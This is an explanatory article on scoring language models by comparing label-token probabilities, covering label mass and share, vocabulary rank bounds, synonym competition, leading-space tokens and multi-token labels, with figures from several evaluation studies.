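# Are label-token logits a reliable way to score language models on classification?

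## How does label-token scoring work?

Label-token scoring uses a language model to sort texts into classes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The user picks one word for each class, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, gives the model a review, and compares the probabilities that each word comes next. The word with the higher probability counts as the model's answer. The 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, and many published benchmark results use similar comparisons.

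The method picks the more likely label word even when both words are very unlikely. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) warned in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that choices between such small probabilities may be effectively random and may lead researchers to overestimate what the models can do. Judging that warning requires knowing which numbers the method uses and which it discards.

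### One review, step by step

A user might want a language model to classify the short film review "A slow start, but the last hour is superb." Almost any text could follow the review, so the user adds a lead-in, such as "All in all, the film was". The review and lead-in together form the prompt, x. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text ranging from single characters to whole words, each with its own number. The vocabulary, V, is the complete list of tokens that a model can read and write. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

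The prompt then goes through the network once, in what engineers call a forward pass. For the position right after the prompt, the network outputs one number for each token in V. These numbers are the logits. A logit z(v) can be any real number, and only the differences between logits matter. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p(v|x) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in V

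The resulting probabilities are all greater than zero and add up to one. Because the denominator covers the full vocabulary, a higher logit for "great", "a" or "too" lowers the probability of "positive", just as a higher logit for "negative" does.

In this example "positive" and "negative" are the label tokens, the tokens that stand for the classes, and their softmax values are the label probabilities. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that p(positive|x) = 0.018 and p(negative|x) = 0.006. The scorer ignores the remaining 0.976 and applies a single rule:

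answer(x) = the label ℓ with the largest p(ℓ|x)

It returns "positive", which is correct. An evaluator repeats this for every text in a test set with known classes, and the model's accuracy is the fraction of correct answers.

That figure is compared with chance accuracy, the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 1/K for K equally frequent classes. Pecher and colleagues used three test sets. SST-2 has sentences from film reviews in two classes, so chance is 50%. AG News has news items in four topics and MMLU has exam-style questions with four options, A to D, so chance is about 25% for both. A scorer that returned the same label for every text would also get chance accuracy on a balanced test set. Pecher and colleagues call the whole procedure "logit evaluation" and the label probabilities "logit values", although the figures they report are softmax outputs between 0 and 1.

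Not every answer fits into one token. For an answer y made up of m tokens, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the general form:

log p(y|x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), where the sum runs over the m tokens

Each further token can only lower the summed log-probability, so short answers tend to score higher, and evaluators often divide by the answer's length in tokens or bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the summed form, which it calls "ranked classification", and *JET* (2026) also scores the text of each answer instead of an arbitrary option letter. One-token labels avoid the length problem. They also need less compute, since one forward pass gives the probabilities of all of them, while k longer answers can take k passes.

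Scoring letters instead of full answers can change a model's score a lot. In 2023, the model-hosting company Hugging Face tested several models on different implementations of MMLU. Its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% when the code compared the four letters and 48.8% when it compared the letters together with the answer texts. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole gap.

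### Label mass and label share

The label probabilities carry two separate pieces of information. One is how much probability the labels receive together, the label mass:

m(x) = Σ p(ℓ|x), where the sum runs over the labels

The other is how the labels divide that amount among themselves. A label's share is its probability divided by the mass, q(ℓ|x) = p(ℓ|x) / m(x), so the shares add up to one. It follows that

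p(ℓ|x) = m(x) · q(ℓ|x)

For the review above, m(x) = 0.018 + 0.006 = 0.024. The share of "positive" is 0.75 and that of "negative" 0.25.

The mass is the same number for every label of a given text, so it cannot change which label comes first. One can see this in the logits as well. Both label probabilities have the same full-vocabulary sum in the denominator, and it cancels when one divides by the mass. With two labels what is left is

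q(positive|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(positive) − z(negative))))

A logit gap of 1.1 between the two labels gives the higher-scoring label a share of 0.75, whatever the logits of the other 128,000 or so tokens. If a different prompt raised the two label probabilities to 0.45 and 0.15, their mass would rise twenty-fivefold to 0.60, but the share and the answer would not change. Dividing both probabilities by a thousand would not change the share or the answer either.

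Label-token scoring therefore depends only on the share. A low mass does no harm by itself if the share still follows the content of the review. Whether it does must be measured, because it can't be derived from the algebra.

The mass does affect comparisons of label probabilities across texts. Suppose a second review has a mass of 0.10 and a "positive" share of 0.30. Its p(positive|x) is 0.03, higher than the first review's 0.018, even though "positive" is the more likely label only for the first review. Ranking the two by the raw probability of "positive" would therefore put them in the wrong order. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, make the same split on a logarithmic scale, log p = log m + log q, to analyse a confidence score that uses the probability of only one label. They call the label mass "option mass".

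### Minimal prompts and instruction prompts

The lead-in "All in all, the film was" comes from the appendix to a paper by Pecher and colleagues, who tried ten prompts in each of two formats on every test set. It belongs to the minimal format, which gives the text and a lead-in but not the task or the permitted answers, so "superb" would be a good next word. Minimal prompts go back to the GPT-3 paper, and many later studies of how wording affects accuracy have reused them.

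An instruction prompt states the task and lists the labels. One SST-2 prompt begins "Classify the sentiment expressed in the sentence" and continues "Choose one of the following: negative; positive". The review comes after "Sentence:", and the prompt ends with "Sentiment:", where the label should come next. The instruction and minimal formats are less distinct for MMLU. One minimal MMLU prompt begins "Please answer the following question", which states a task without indicating that the answer should be a single letter.

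The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues an instruction as it would any other text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions. Pecher and colleagues ran the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters.

A third way to convey the task is to put in-context examples, which are solved cases, in the prompt before the case to classify. After a few reviews that each end in "positive" or "negative", even a base model is likely to continue with one of those labels. Pecher and colleagues used two examples per class, and evaluators usually give five for MMLU.

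### The alternative: let the model write

Generation scoring takes the class from text that the model writes. Pecher and colleagues have the model continue the prompt for up to 50 tokens, always adding the most probable one. For the reviews and news items, a program converts the output to lower case and searches it for each label as a separate word. If exactly one label appears, the program takes it as the answer. If none or more than one appears, the input gets no class and the model gets no credit.

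Under this rule, "The film was great" gets no credit, and neither does "more positive than negative", so a model that understood every review could still score well below chance. More flexible extraction helps, but Biderman and colleagues point out that models format their answers in different ways, so no single search pattern suits all of them. They also note that without the outputs and the extraction code, it is hard to tell a wrong answer from a right one in the wrong format.

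Label-token scoring needs one forward pass, while generation may need dozens. It gives an answer for every item, leaves no text to parse, and works on models that cannot yet keep to a format. Biderman and colleagues recommend probability-based scoring particularly for small, weak or base models, which it can still rank usefully when they write poorly. They consider generation the better proxy for applications in which people read what the model writes.

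Label-token scoring requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces withhold or restrict. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of models that grade answers about images, used an interface to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that returns only the 20 most probable tokens. Any rating token outside those 20 received a fixed probability of 0.00001, so two missing labels would tie even if the model had given them different probabilities.

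### The blind spot

Label-token scoring always returns one of the permitted labels, so it can credit a model with an answer it would not have written. Hugging Face gives a constructed example of a multiple-choice question for which the correct letter is the most probable of the four, but the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is "Zygote". The model earns a point when only the letters are compared, but would have earned none if it had written its answer, because it would have written "Zygote". Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide from a team at the same company, also warns that comparing fixed choices can favour models that would have written something else. Guo and colleagues describe the same property in scorers for several other tasks, which return a number even when the model's next token lies outside the permitted set.

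The model's most likely continuation can agree with the score even when it isn't a label. If the most likely word after "All in all, the film was" is "superb", the model has in effect called the review positive, which agrees with a scorer that picks "positive". If the most likely continuation is the start of a plot summary, the model has given no opinion to compare with the score. The label share looks the same in both cases, so an evaluator cannot distinguish them from the score alone.

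### Where the method is in use in 2026

Generation has become the main format for finished chat models, according to Open Evals. Probability comparisons remain standard for base models and for checkpoints during training. For example, *Project Greenhouse* (2026) scored its base models on MMLU with five in-context examples and took the most probable letter as the answer. It used the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source library that Biderman and colleagues develop. Guo and colleagues counted 8,412 tasks in the library with a fixed set of permitted answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports base-model results on both multiple-choice and ranked-classification tasks. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes likelihood-based and generative evaluation as the two common protocols for base models.

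Label-token scoring is also used with model judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of the judges receives a question, a response and a criterion, and the scorer compares the next-token probabilities of "Yes" and "No". It passes the difference of their logarithms through the logistic function, which gives the label share of "Yes", and counts the criterion as met if that share is at least 0.5. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computes the same share for a judge of reasoning, but first adds up the probabilities of all tokens that can express each verdict. It uses the share as a graded confidence score because a bare yes or no would discard most of the information needed to rank answers.

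Guo and colleagues also counted configurations in three software packages. Their interest was in prompts that quote one question and ask another, where the model may answer the quoted question first, so the three counts do not all measure the use of label-token scoring:

- lm-polygraph, a library for estimating how confident a model is, enables a score named P(True) in 23 of its 30 evaluation configurations. The prompt asks the model whether its own earlier answer is true, and the score is the probability of the token "True". That is a raw label probability, with the mass still in it and no comparison with "False".
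- AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares two responses to an instruction, reads the probabilities of a fixed set of labels in 12 of its 44 judge configurations, including the default of version 2.0. This is label-token scoring in the full sense.
- OpenCompass, a benchmark suite, has 131 dataset configurations with a grading prompt and a model as judge. In 27 of them the prompt quotes a lettered question, and the software takes the first capital A or B in the judge's written output as the verdict. This is generation scoring, exposed to a similar error because a letter that answers the quoted question can pass for a verdict.

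All three are counts of configurations that ship with the software, and they give no indication of how often anyone runs them.

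## How small are the label probabilities, and where do the labels rank?

Pecher and colleagues base their warning on measurements showing that the labels receive little probability. They tested six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B, and averaged the label probabilities over the ten prompts of each format. They took or adapted the prompts from earlier studies, and when they could not find ten that differed enough, they used GPT-4o to write the rest.

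With minimal prompts, base LLaMA-3.1 gives "negative" an average probability of 0.006 and "positive" 0.019. Instruction prompts raise these averages to 0.23 and 0.30. The AG News labels average between 0.00005 (for "world") and 0.00025 (for "sports") with minimal prompts, and between 0.03 and 0.11 with instruction prompts. The four MMLU letters change least, from 0.01–0.02 to 0.04–0.07.

The average label mass for a test set is the sum of its labels' averages. The table shows this sum for all six models, with values for the minimal prompts before the arrow and values for the instruction prompts after it.

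| Model | SST-2 | MMLU | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, base | 0.025 → 0.53 | 0.075 → 0.21 | 0.0006 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.012 → 0.69 | 0.15 → 0.41 | 0.007 → 0.61 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, base | 0.008 → 0.39 | 0.051 → 0.021 | 0.0003 → 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.017 → 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.62 | 0.002 → 0.27 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, base | 0.002 → 0.039 | 0.031 → 0.047 | 0.0003 → 0.062 |
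| LLaMA-2-13B, instruction-tuned | 0.019 → 0.078 | 0.049 → 0.11 | 0.005 → 0.35 |

The instruction prompts raise the label mass in 17 of the 18 comparisons, by almost 600-fold for base LLaMA-3.1 on AG News. The exception is base LLaMA-3.2 on MMLU, where the mass falls by more than half. The mass can also stay low with an instruction, as it does for base LLaMA-2, which never puts more than about 6% of its probability on the labels in any format.

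Pecher and colleagues write that label probabilities under minimal prompts are often between 0.00001 and 0.001. They report 60 average label probabilities for these prompts, one for each of ten labels on each of six models. Twenty are below 0.001, and 19 of those come from AG News. Most of the SST-2 and MMLU averages are between 0.004 and 0.07, which is low for a permitted answer but well above the range they describe as common.

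Adding solved examples or a chat template to the prompt also changed the label mass substantially. With minimal prompts and two solved examples per class, base LLaMA-3.1 had a label mass of 0.28 on SST-2, 0.42 on MMLU and 0.41 on AG News. For instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1 with instruction prompts, the chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, raised the mass on MMLU from 0.41 to 0.63 but cut it on SST-2 from 0.69 to 0.02.

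Adding solved examples to the instruction prompt changed the base models' average probability for any SST-2 or AG News label by no more than 0.0005. Several solved examples would normally shift next-token probabilities by more than that, and on MMLU they did. The examples may not have reached the models in the SST-2 and AG News runs.

### How far down the vocabulary can a label be?

Besides reporting small probabilities, Pecher and colleagues state that they put the labels in the "lower 50%" of tokens. One can test this without running a model. A token's rank is its position when all tokens in the vocabulary are sorted from most to least probable. Suppose that k tokens each have probability p or more. Together they have at least k · p, and since all the probabilities sum to one, k can be at most 1/p. A token with probability p therefore satisfies

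rank ≤ 1/p

A token with probability 0.001 is always among the 1,000 most probable. Their share of the vocabulary depends on the model. The Llama 3 models have 128,256 tokens (128,000 ordinary tokens and 256 special markers), according to a thread HV-Khurdula opened on the Hugging Face page for Llama 3.2. Llama 2 has 32,000, according to Lilly Tech Systems' *Tokenizers by Model*.

| Label probability | Lowest possible position | Position as a share of Llama 3's vocabulary | Position as a share of Llama 2's vocabulary |
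|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100th | top 0.1% | top 0.3% |
| 0.001 | 1,000th | top 0.8% | top 3% |
| 0.00025 | 4,000th | top 3% | top 13% |
| 0.00005 | 20,000th | top 16% | top 63% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000th | top 78% | no limit |

A token in the lower half of Llama 3's vocabulary ranks below 64,128th place, so its probability must be under about 0.000016. For Llama 2, the cut-off is about 0.00006. A label with a probability of 0.001 must therefore be in the upper half for either model. The SST-2 averages for base LLaMA-3.1 are higher still, at 0.006 and 0.019, and labels with those probabilities would rank no lower than about 160th and 50th.

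None of the 40 averages for the Llama 3 models under minimal prompts is below the cut-off. The lowest is 0.00003, for "world" in base LLaMA-3.2. With LLaMA-2, two averages for the base model are low enough (0.00003 for "world" and 0.00001 for the science and technology label). One average for the instruction-tuned model is at the cut-off.

The most probable label has a tighter limit on its rank. With K labels, it has at least 1/K of the label mass m, so its rank is at most K/m. AG News has four labels, so on an item with a mass of 0.00055, the average for base LLaMA-3.1, the most probable label has a probability of at least 0.00014. That puts it in the top 7,300 tokens, or the top 6% of the vocabulary, even if the other labels rank much lower.

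A token with a probability below the cut-off may rank in the lower half of the vocabulary, but it doesn't have to. If a model gives one token nearly all the probability, every other token has a tiny probability, even the second most likely. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gives its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995. Its 20th most likely token averages about 0.0000003, which is far below the cut-off for either Llama vocabulary.

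### What the averages can hide

The limit applies to one label on one text, whereas the published figures are averages. A few high values can raise an average even when nearly all the others are tiny. Suppose a label has a probability of 0.00001 on 99 news items and 0.015 on one more. Its average over the 100 items is 0.00016, the same as base LLaMA-3.1's average for "business" under minimal prompts. The label could then be in the lower half of the vocabulary for 99% of the items, even though applying the limit to the average would place it in the top 5%.

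Some spread of this kind is expected. The average for "business" covers the whole test set, and three quarters of the articles are about something else. An accurate model should give the word less probability on those articles.

The averages also combine prompts with very different label probabilities. Pecher and colleagues split the prompts in each format into those above and below the overall mean label probability. For LLaMA-3.1 on MMLU with minimal prompts, the higher group averaged 0.031 and the lower group 0.00024, a 130-fold difference. On AG News, the lower group averaged 0.00002 for LLaMA-3.1 and 0.00001 for each of the other two models. These values are close to the Llama 3 cut-off and well under the Llama 2 one, so many individual labels could have ranked in the lower half of the vocabulary with those prompts. LLaMA-3.1 was still about 66% accurate with the same prompts, compared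 with the 25% expected from guessing.

The claim about the lower half may therefore be true of some AG News items, particularly with the weakest prompts. It is false for any item whose label probability is near the top of the range for which Pecher and colleagues make it, and it cannot be true of a typical SST-2 or MMLU item in their results.

### What "lower 50%" may mean

When Pecher and colleagues write of "the lower 50% of the most probable tokens" in the model's vocabulary, they could mean the lower half of the whole vocabulary or the lower half of a shortlist of the most probable tokens. They describe collecting the values of all the labels together with the 20 most probable tokens. If those 20 are the shortlist, the labels would rank between 11th and 20th, among the model's most likely next tokens. That would not support the idea that the labels' values are random noise.

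The data they describe would give a label's exact rank only if the label was in the top 20. For any other label, at least 20 tokens would be more probable, and the 1/p limit on its rank would still apply. They may have computed full ranks separately but report none.

The top 20 tokens do allow a better limit. Let T be their combined probability. The other tokens share 1 − T, so at most (1 − T)/p of them can have probability p or more, and a label outside the top 20 satisfies

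rank ≤ 20 + (1 − T)/p

If the top 20 tokens had 80% of the probability (an invented figure), a label with a probability of 0.00001 would rank no lower than about 20,000th, in the top 16% of Llama 3's vocabulary. The simpler limit of 1/p, which ignores the top 20 tokens, would only place it no lower than 100,000th. To rank in the lower half of the vocabulary, the label would need a probability below about 0.000003. Anyone with the recorded values could run this calculation for every item and mostly settle where the labels rank.

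Researchers who use commercial models can often see probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which has models answer survey questions as people from different countries, requests the top 20 first tokens and keeps those that are valid option letters. For each missing option, it estimates a capped value from the probability left over after those 20. If no option has a usable probability, it gives them all the same value. In these cases an option's real probability and rank are unknown, and the equal values come from the procedure instead of the model.

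### Label mass in other studies

Other measurements of how much probability models put on valid answers vary just as widely. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) used sentences such as one about drawing a marble from a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles, which stops just before the marble's colour. The sentence contains both possible answers but no instruction. Eight base models put between 0.30 and 0.54 of their probability on the two colour words, counting versions with a capital letter or a leading space. Base Llama-3.1-8B put 0.38 on them, while its instruction-tuned version, which was also told to match the numbers, put 0.80. Lovering and colleagues considered a total of about 0.30 too low to show whether a model had grasped the task, and began to interpret the split between the words when the total was above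 about 0.75.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, October 2026) reports a stricter measure for 18 families of open models. The prompt asks for a random whole number from 1 to N, and the measure, "valid mass", is the total probability that the model writes one of the permitted numbers and then stops. Base models saw two solved examples first. With N = 30, valid mass was 0.979 for base Llama-3.1-8B and 0.995 for base OLMo-2-7B. The lowest valid mass among the model and prompt combinations that Ansari kept for the main analysis was 0.211.

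A few models were far below that. Base Mistral-7B had a valid mass of 0.027 despite the two examples. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B had 0.002 in an ordinary chat prompt and 0.026 when Ansari started its reply with "Answer: ". The Qwen3 models, which by default write out their reasoning before answering, had about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. For the smallest of them, the marker that opens the reasoning had a probability of 0.99965, which left almost no probability for a number in first position.

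Valid mass also requires the model to stop after its answer, so it can be low even when the first token is a good answer. With N = 5, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B gave the digit 3 a probability of 0.797 when its reply began with "Answer: ", but its valid mass was below 0.00005 because it almost never stopped after the number. Label-token scoring uses only the first token, so it would have recorded a high label mass for the same reply.

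Base Llama-3.1-8B appears in all three studies. It puts about 0.06% of its probability on valid answers for news topics under minimal prompts, 38% for the marbles and 98% for the random numbers. The three measures differ in which spellings they count and in whether the model must stop, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold, so most of the gap must come from the prompts and tasks. A low label mass is therefore weak evidence about the model itself. Newer models depend on the prompt too. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found that four instruction-tuned models each put at least 99.3% of their probability on the option letters on average, while the base version of one of them, Gemma 4 31B, put only 0.13% there given the same chat prompt.

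There is less evidence about ranks, but in one study the labels ranked far above the lower half of the vocabulary. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the moral of a fable from five lettered options, using a main prompt with simple guidelines and one solved example. OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, and the answer letters were consistently among them. On a sample of 100 fables, with three runs each, they scored the models by the most probable letter and by the first token generated. GPT-4o scored 81.5% with the most probable letter and 83.0% with the first token, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0% and 70.0%. Both differences are within the variation between runs.

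## Why does the model put its probability elsewhere?

A model's next-token probabilities add up to one, so any probability that isn't on the labels is on other tokens. Some causes of this loss lower every label's probability by the same factor, which doesn't change the scorer's answer. Others lower one label's probability by a larger factor than another's, which can. For example, if "positive" falls from 0.45 to 0.0045 and "negative" from 0.15 to 0.0075, the answer changes from "positive" to "negative".

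A higher logit for another word, such as "superb", lowers the probability of every label by the same factor, because the labels share the softmax denominator. If one label's probability falls by a larger factor than another's, the difference must come from the labels' own logits, which reflect what the model has learned about where people write "positive" and "negative".

### Other words fit the prompt better

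People rarely call a film "positive". After "All in all, the film was", they write "great" or "a mess", and a model trained on their writing predicts similar words. Pecher and colleagues observed that models given minimal prompts often write free text, such as more description of the film. Some of their lead-ins suit the labels better than others. "My sentiment evaluation is" could easily come before "positive", whereas "The news article is about" would usually come before a name or "the". In MMLU, "It is" suits the text of an answer at least as well as its letter.

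Much of this loss should affect all labels equally, but the AG News averages show that some of it does not. For base LLaMA-3.1, replacing minimal prompts with instruction prompts raises the average probability of "sports" about 300-fold, that of "business" about 640-fold and that of "world" about 2,200-fold. "World" has the lowest average of the four labels with minimal prompts and the highest with instruction prompts. The same reversal occurs for base LLaMA-3.2 and instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1. The articles' content cannot explain it, because the articles are the same with both kinds of prompt. Grammar is a likely reason, since "sports" or "business" can stand alone after "is about", but "world" normally needs "the" before it or a noun after it.

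### Synonyms compete with the label

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) is named after a more specific problem. Many strings can express the same idea, and each takes some of the model's probability. One example asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". The model may well put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is not an option, and little on the correct option, "Whirlpool bath", which is a rare phrase. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA".

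The same thing can happen with a film review. The probabilities below are invented. The remaining 0.50 goes to words that express no opinion.

| Favourable words | Probability | Unfavourable words | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.220 | bad | 0.060 |
| superb | 0.120 | dull | 0.034 |
| wonderful | 0.056 | | |
| **positive** | **0.004** | **negative** | **0.006** |
| All favourable words | 0.400 | All unfavourable words | 0.100 |

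The model is four times as likely to continue with praise as with criticism, yet the scorer answers "negative", with a label share of 0.60. To see why, write each label's probability as a product:

p(label) = P(concept) · f(label)

Here P(concept) is the total probability of all words that express the class, and f is the label's share of that total. "Positive" gets 1% of the favourable total, and "negative" gets 6% of the unfavourable total. The scorer picks the wrong label whenever the ratio between the two shares (here 6) exceeds the ratio between the two concept probabilities (here 4). If both labels got 1%, the label mass would be only 0.005, lower than in the table, but the scorer would pick the right label.

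If the fractions stay the same from review to review, they bias the scorer toward one label by a constant factor. In this example, the scorer would answer "positive" only when praise was more than six times as likely as criticism. If the fractions vary with the text, no single correction can remove the bias.

Holtzman and colleagues tested their explanation on COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gives the first ending more probability, although bars usually close at fixed times. A flipped version puts each reason first and scores the same ending, "the bar closed", after it. Both options are now scored on the same string, so paraphrases of that string cannot favour one of them, and GPT-3 picks the right reason. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability of that answer from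 about −16 to −20 in the original version, but left the flipped score at about −12.

The accuracies on the whole dataset support the explanation less clearly. Holtzman and colleagues tested eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and report that choosing the most probable option works better on the flipped questions, but accuracy rose for four models, fell for three and stayed the same for one. The average gain was 0.7 points, and the largest GPT-3 model fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. They also stress that all the scoring rules that use the premise reach the same accuracy on the flipped questions, but this follows from the design, since the rules differ only in how they treat different endings. The flipped sentences are also less natural, which may hide part of the benefit.

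Dividing each label's probability by its probability after a short, neutral lead-in raised the accuracy of four GPT-3 models on SST-2 by between 8 and 26 points. On AG News, the effect of this correction ranged from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 0.5. The models evidently favored one of the SST-2 labels regardless of the input, but the gains don't show whether synonyms were the cause, because the correction removes such an advantage whatever its source.

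### A label with and without its leading space

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and " D", with a leading space, is token 423, and each has its own probability. The token to score is the one with the space if the prompt ends with "Answer:", and the one without if the prompt already ends with a space.

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared these two arrangements, after finding that published studies and evaluation software used both. They ran 15 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on MMLU and five other multiple-choice datasets. Every model did better on MMLU when the space was part of the label token, and for 13 of them the difference was statistically significant. These are four of the results:

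| Model | MMLU accuracy, space in the prompt | MMLU accuracy, space in the label token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 71.2% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |

The best model changes from Llama to Qwen, but the two were only 0.4 points apart, so a small shift was enough to reorder them. The median gain on MMLU was 0.7 points and the largest was 2.5. The effect can be much bigger on other datasets. Qwen 2.5 72B gained over 11% on HellaSwag, where a model has to choose the right continuation of a short passage.

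The likely reason is that the tokenizer would normally turn "Answer: D" into a colon followed by " D", so a separate space followed by "D" is rare in the model's training data. Digits serve as a control because Llama's tokenizer always splits " 1" into a space and "1". Both arrangements therefore score the same token, and Llama 3.1 8B got 62.2% with either. With letters, its gain shrank from 2.5 points to 1.9 when the prompt contained five solved examples, and to a statistically insignificant 0.5 when the model reasoned before answering.

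The space also affected calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 2.6 to 0.5 percentage points when the space was part of the label token. Accuracy and this measure of confidence both depend only on the label shares, so the space cannot have changed the probabilities of all four letters by exactly the same factor.

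An evaluator can also score the wrong form of a label for the prompt, which *Mind the Gap* avoided. Guo and colleagues scored letters with and without a leading space in a test where a Qwen3 model answered 240 multiple-choice questions from short notes. The reply began on a new line, so the letter without a space was the natural next token, and the four such letters had a median mass of about 1. The letters with a space had a median mass of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ when the note contained the answer and 10⁻¹¹ when it came from an unrelated passage. Using the wrong form cut the label mass by a factor of about a hundred billion or more, but it lowered the four letters almost equally, so both forms gave the same answer to 96.25% of the questions. Accuracy was 69.6% with the space and 72.1% without it, a difference of six questions.

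Sometimes the model puts the missing probability on a bare space. In another test by Guo and colleagues, the permitted answers were five numbers, and the chat templates of Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B ended without a space or line break. A bare space was the most likely next token on 30 of 64 items for Mistral and 35 for Falcon. When the researchers added a space to the prompt, a digit became the most likely token on 63 of 64 for each model.

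In the prompts that Pecher and colleagues print, at least 25 of the 30 minimal prompts and at least 21 of the 30 instruction prompts end in a space, and three of the minimal MMLU prompts end in a line break. The paper describes the scored tokens only as those "corresponding to each label", without specifying whether they include a space. The trailing spaces may therefore have lowered some label probabilities, by creating an unusual token sequence or a mismatch with the scored label tokens. They are unlikely to explain the large gap between the two formats, since both formats have them. Base LLaMA-3.1 also reached a label mass of 0.53 on SST-2 with instruction prompts that end in a space.

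### Capitals and other variants split the vote

A model can write the same choice as "A", "a" or " A", and a scorer that looks up only one of them misses the others. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, added up such variants when they tested models on multiple-choice questions. They report many cases in which this changed the top answer, though they do not count them. In the pattern they describe, "B" is the most probable single token, followed by "A", "a" and "b". With invented numbers:

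- "A" has a probability of 0.28 and "a" 0.10, which makes 0.38 for option A.
- "B" has a probability of 0.30 and "b" 0.02, which makes 0.32 for option B.

A scorer that counts only the capital letters picks B, and one that adds the probabilities of the lower-case variants picks A. The two would have agreed if the lower-case letters had taken the same fraction of each option's probability. Easley and Farquhar describe summing "logit values", but their example adds probabilities, which is correct. Adding two logits would multiply the unnormalised probabilities, which would not give the chance of writing one variant or the other.

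The same applies to variants with and without a space. In the random-number study, Ansari added the probabilities of both forms of every number, and warned that scoring only one form gives a plausible but wrong result, with no sign of the error in the output.

Adding the probabilities of an option's variants can, however, select an answer that the model would not write. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the example of an option with two variants at 0.25 each and another with a single variant at 0.40. The first option wins by 0.50 to 0.40, but a model that always writes its most probable token would write the second. If the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it would choose the first option more often. Which result is right depends on whether the evaluator wants to know the model's overall preference or its most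 likely output.

### Labels of several tokens

Many class names are longer than one token, and some scorers use only the first. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) describes two problems this causes. SST-5, a five-class version of the film-review task, includes "very positive" and "very negative". Both begin with "very", so the scorer always gives them the same value. In TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they need, one class is "Abbreviation", and earlier studies scored only its first token, "Ab". That token can also begin "About" or "Ability", so the class's score includes probability from unrelated words.

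Label mass can be high but carry no information if every option starts with the same token. In G-Eval, a language model rates texts, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompt ends without a space, and Guo and colleagues measured a label mass of about 0.00001 for the digits on Qwen3-4B. Adding a space to the front of each option raised the mass to 0.994. But on all seven models they tested, the tokenizer split each option into a space and a digit, so the first token was always the space and every text got the same scores.

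Whether options share a first token depends on the vocabulary. Guo and colleagues checked 11 models and found that " (A)" and " (B)" shared a first token in all of them, while " yes" and " no" never did. The digits 1 to 5 with a leading space shared a first token in seven models and had separate tokens in the other four.

Scoring the whole label avoids ties but favours short labels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that Llama 3.1 8B, given no examples, chose "Health" and "Sports" far too often when sorting questions from Yahoo into topics. Dividing each label's score by its length, the usual adjustment, led the model to choose "Business & Finance" too often instead.

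A made-up example shows how both errors arise. Suppose "Sports" is one token with a probability of 0.02. "Business" has a probability of 0.01, "&" follows it with a probability of 0.5, and "Finance" follows that with a probability of 0.98. The full label "Business & Finance" then has a probability of 0.0049, so the score for "Sports" is about four times as high. The length adjustment takes the cube root of 0.0049, which is 0.17, and this makes the score for "Business & Finance" more than eight times that of "Sports". The adjusted score is high mainly because "Finance" is easy to predict after "Business &", which has little to do with the question being classified.

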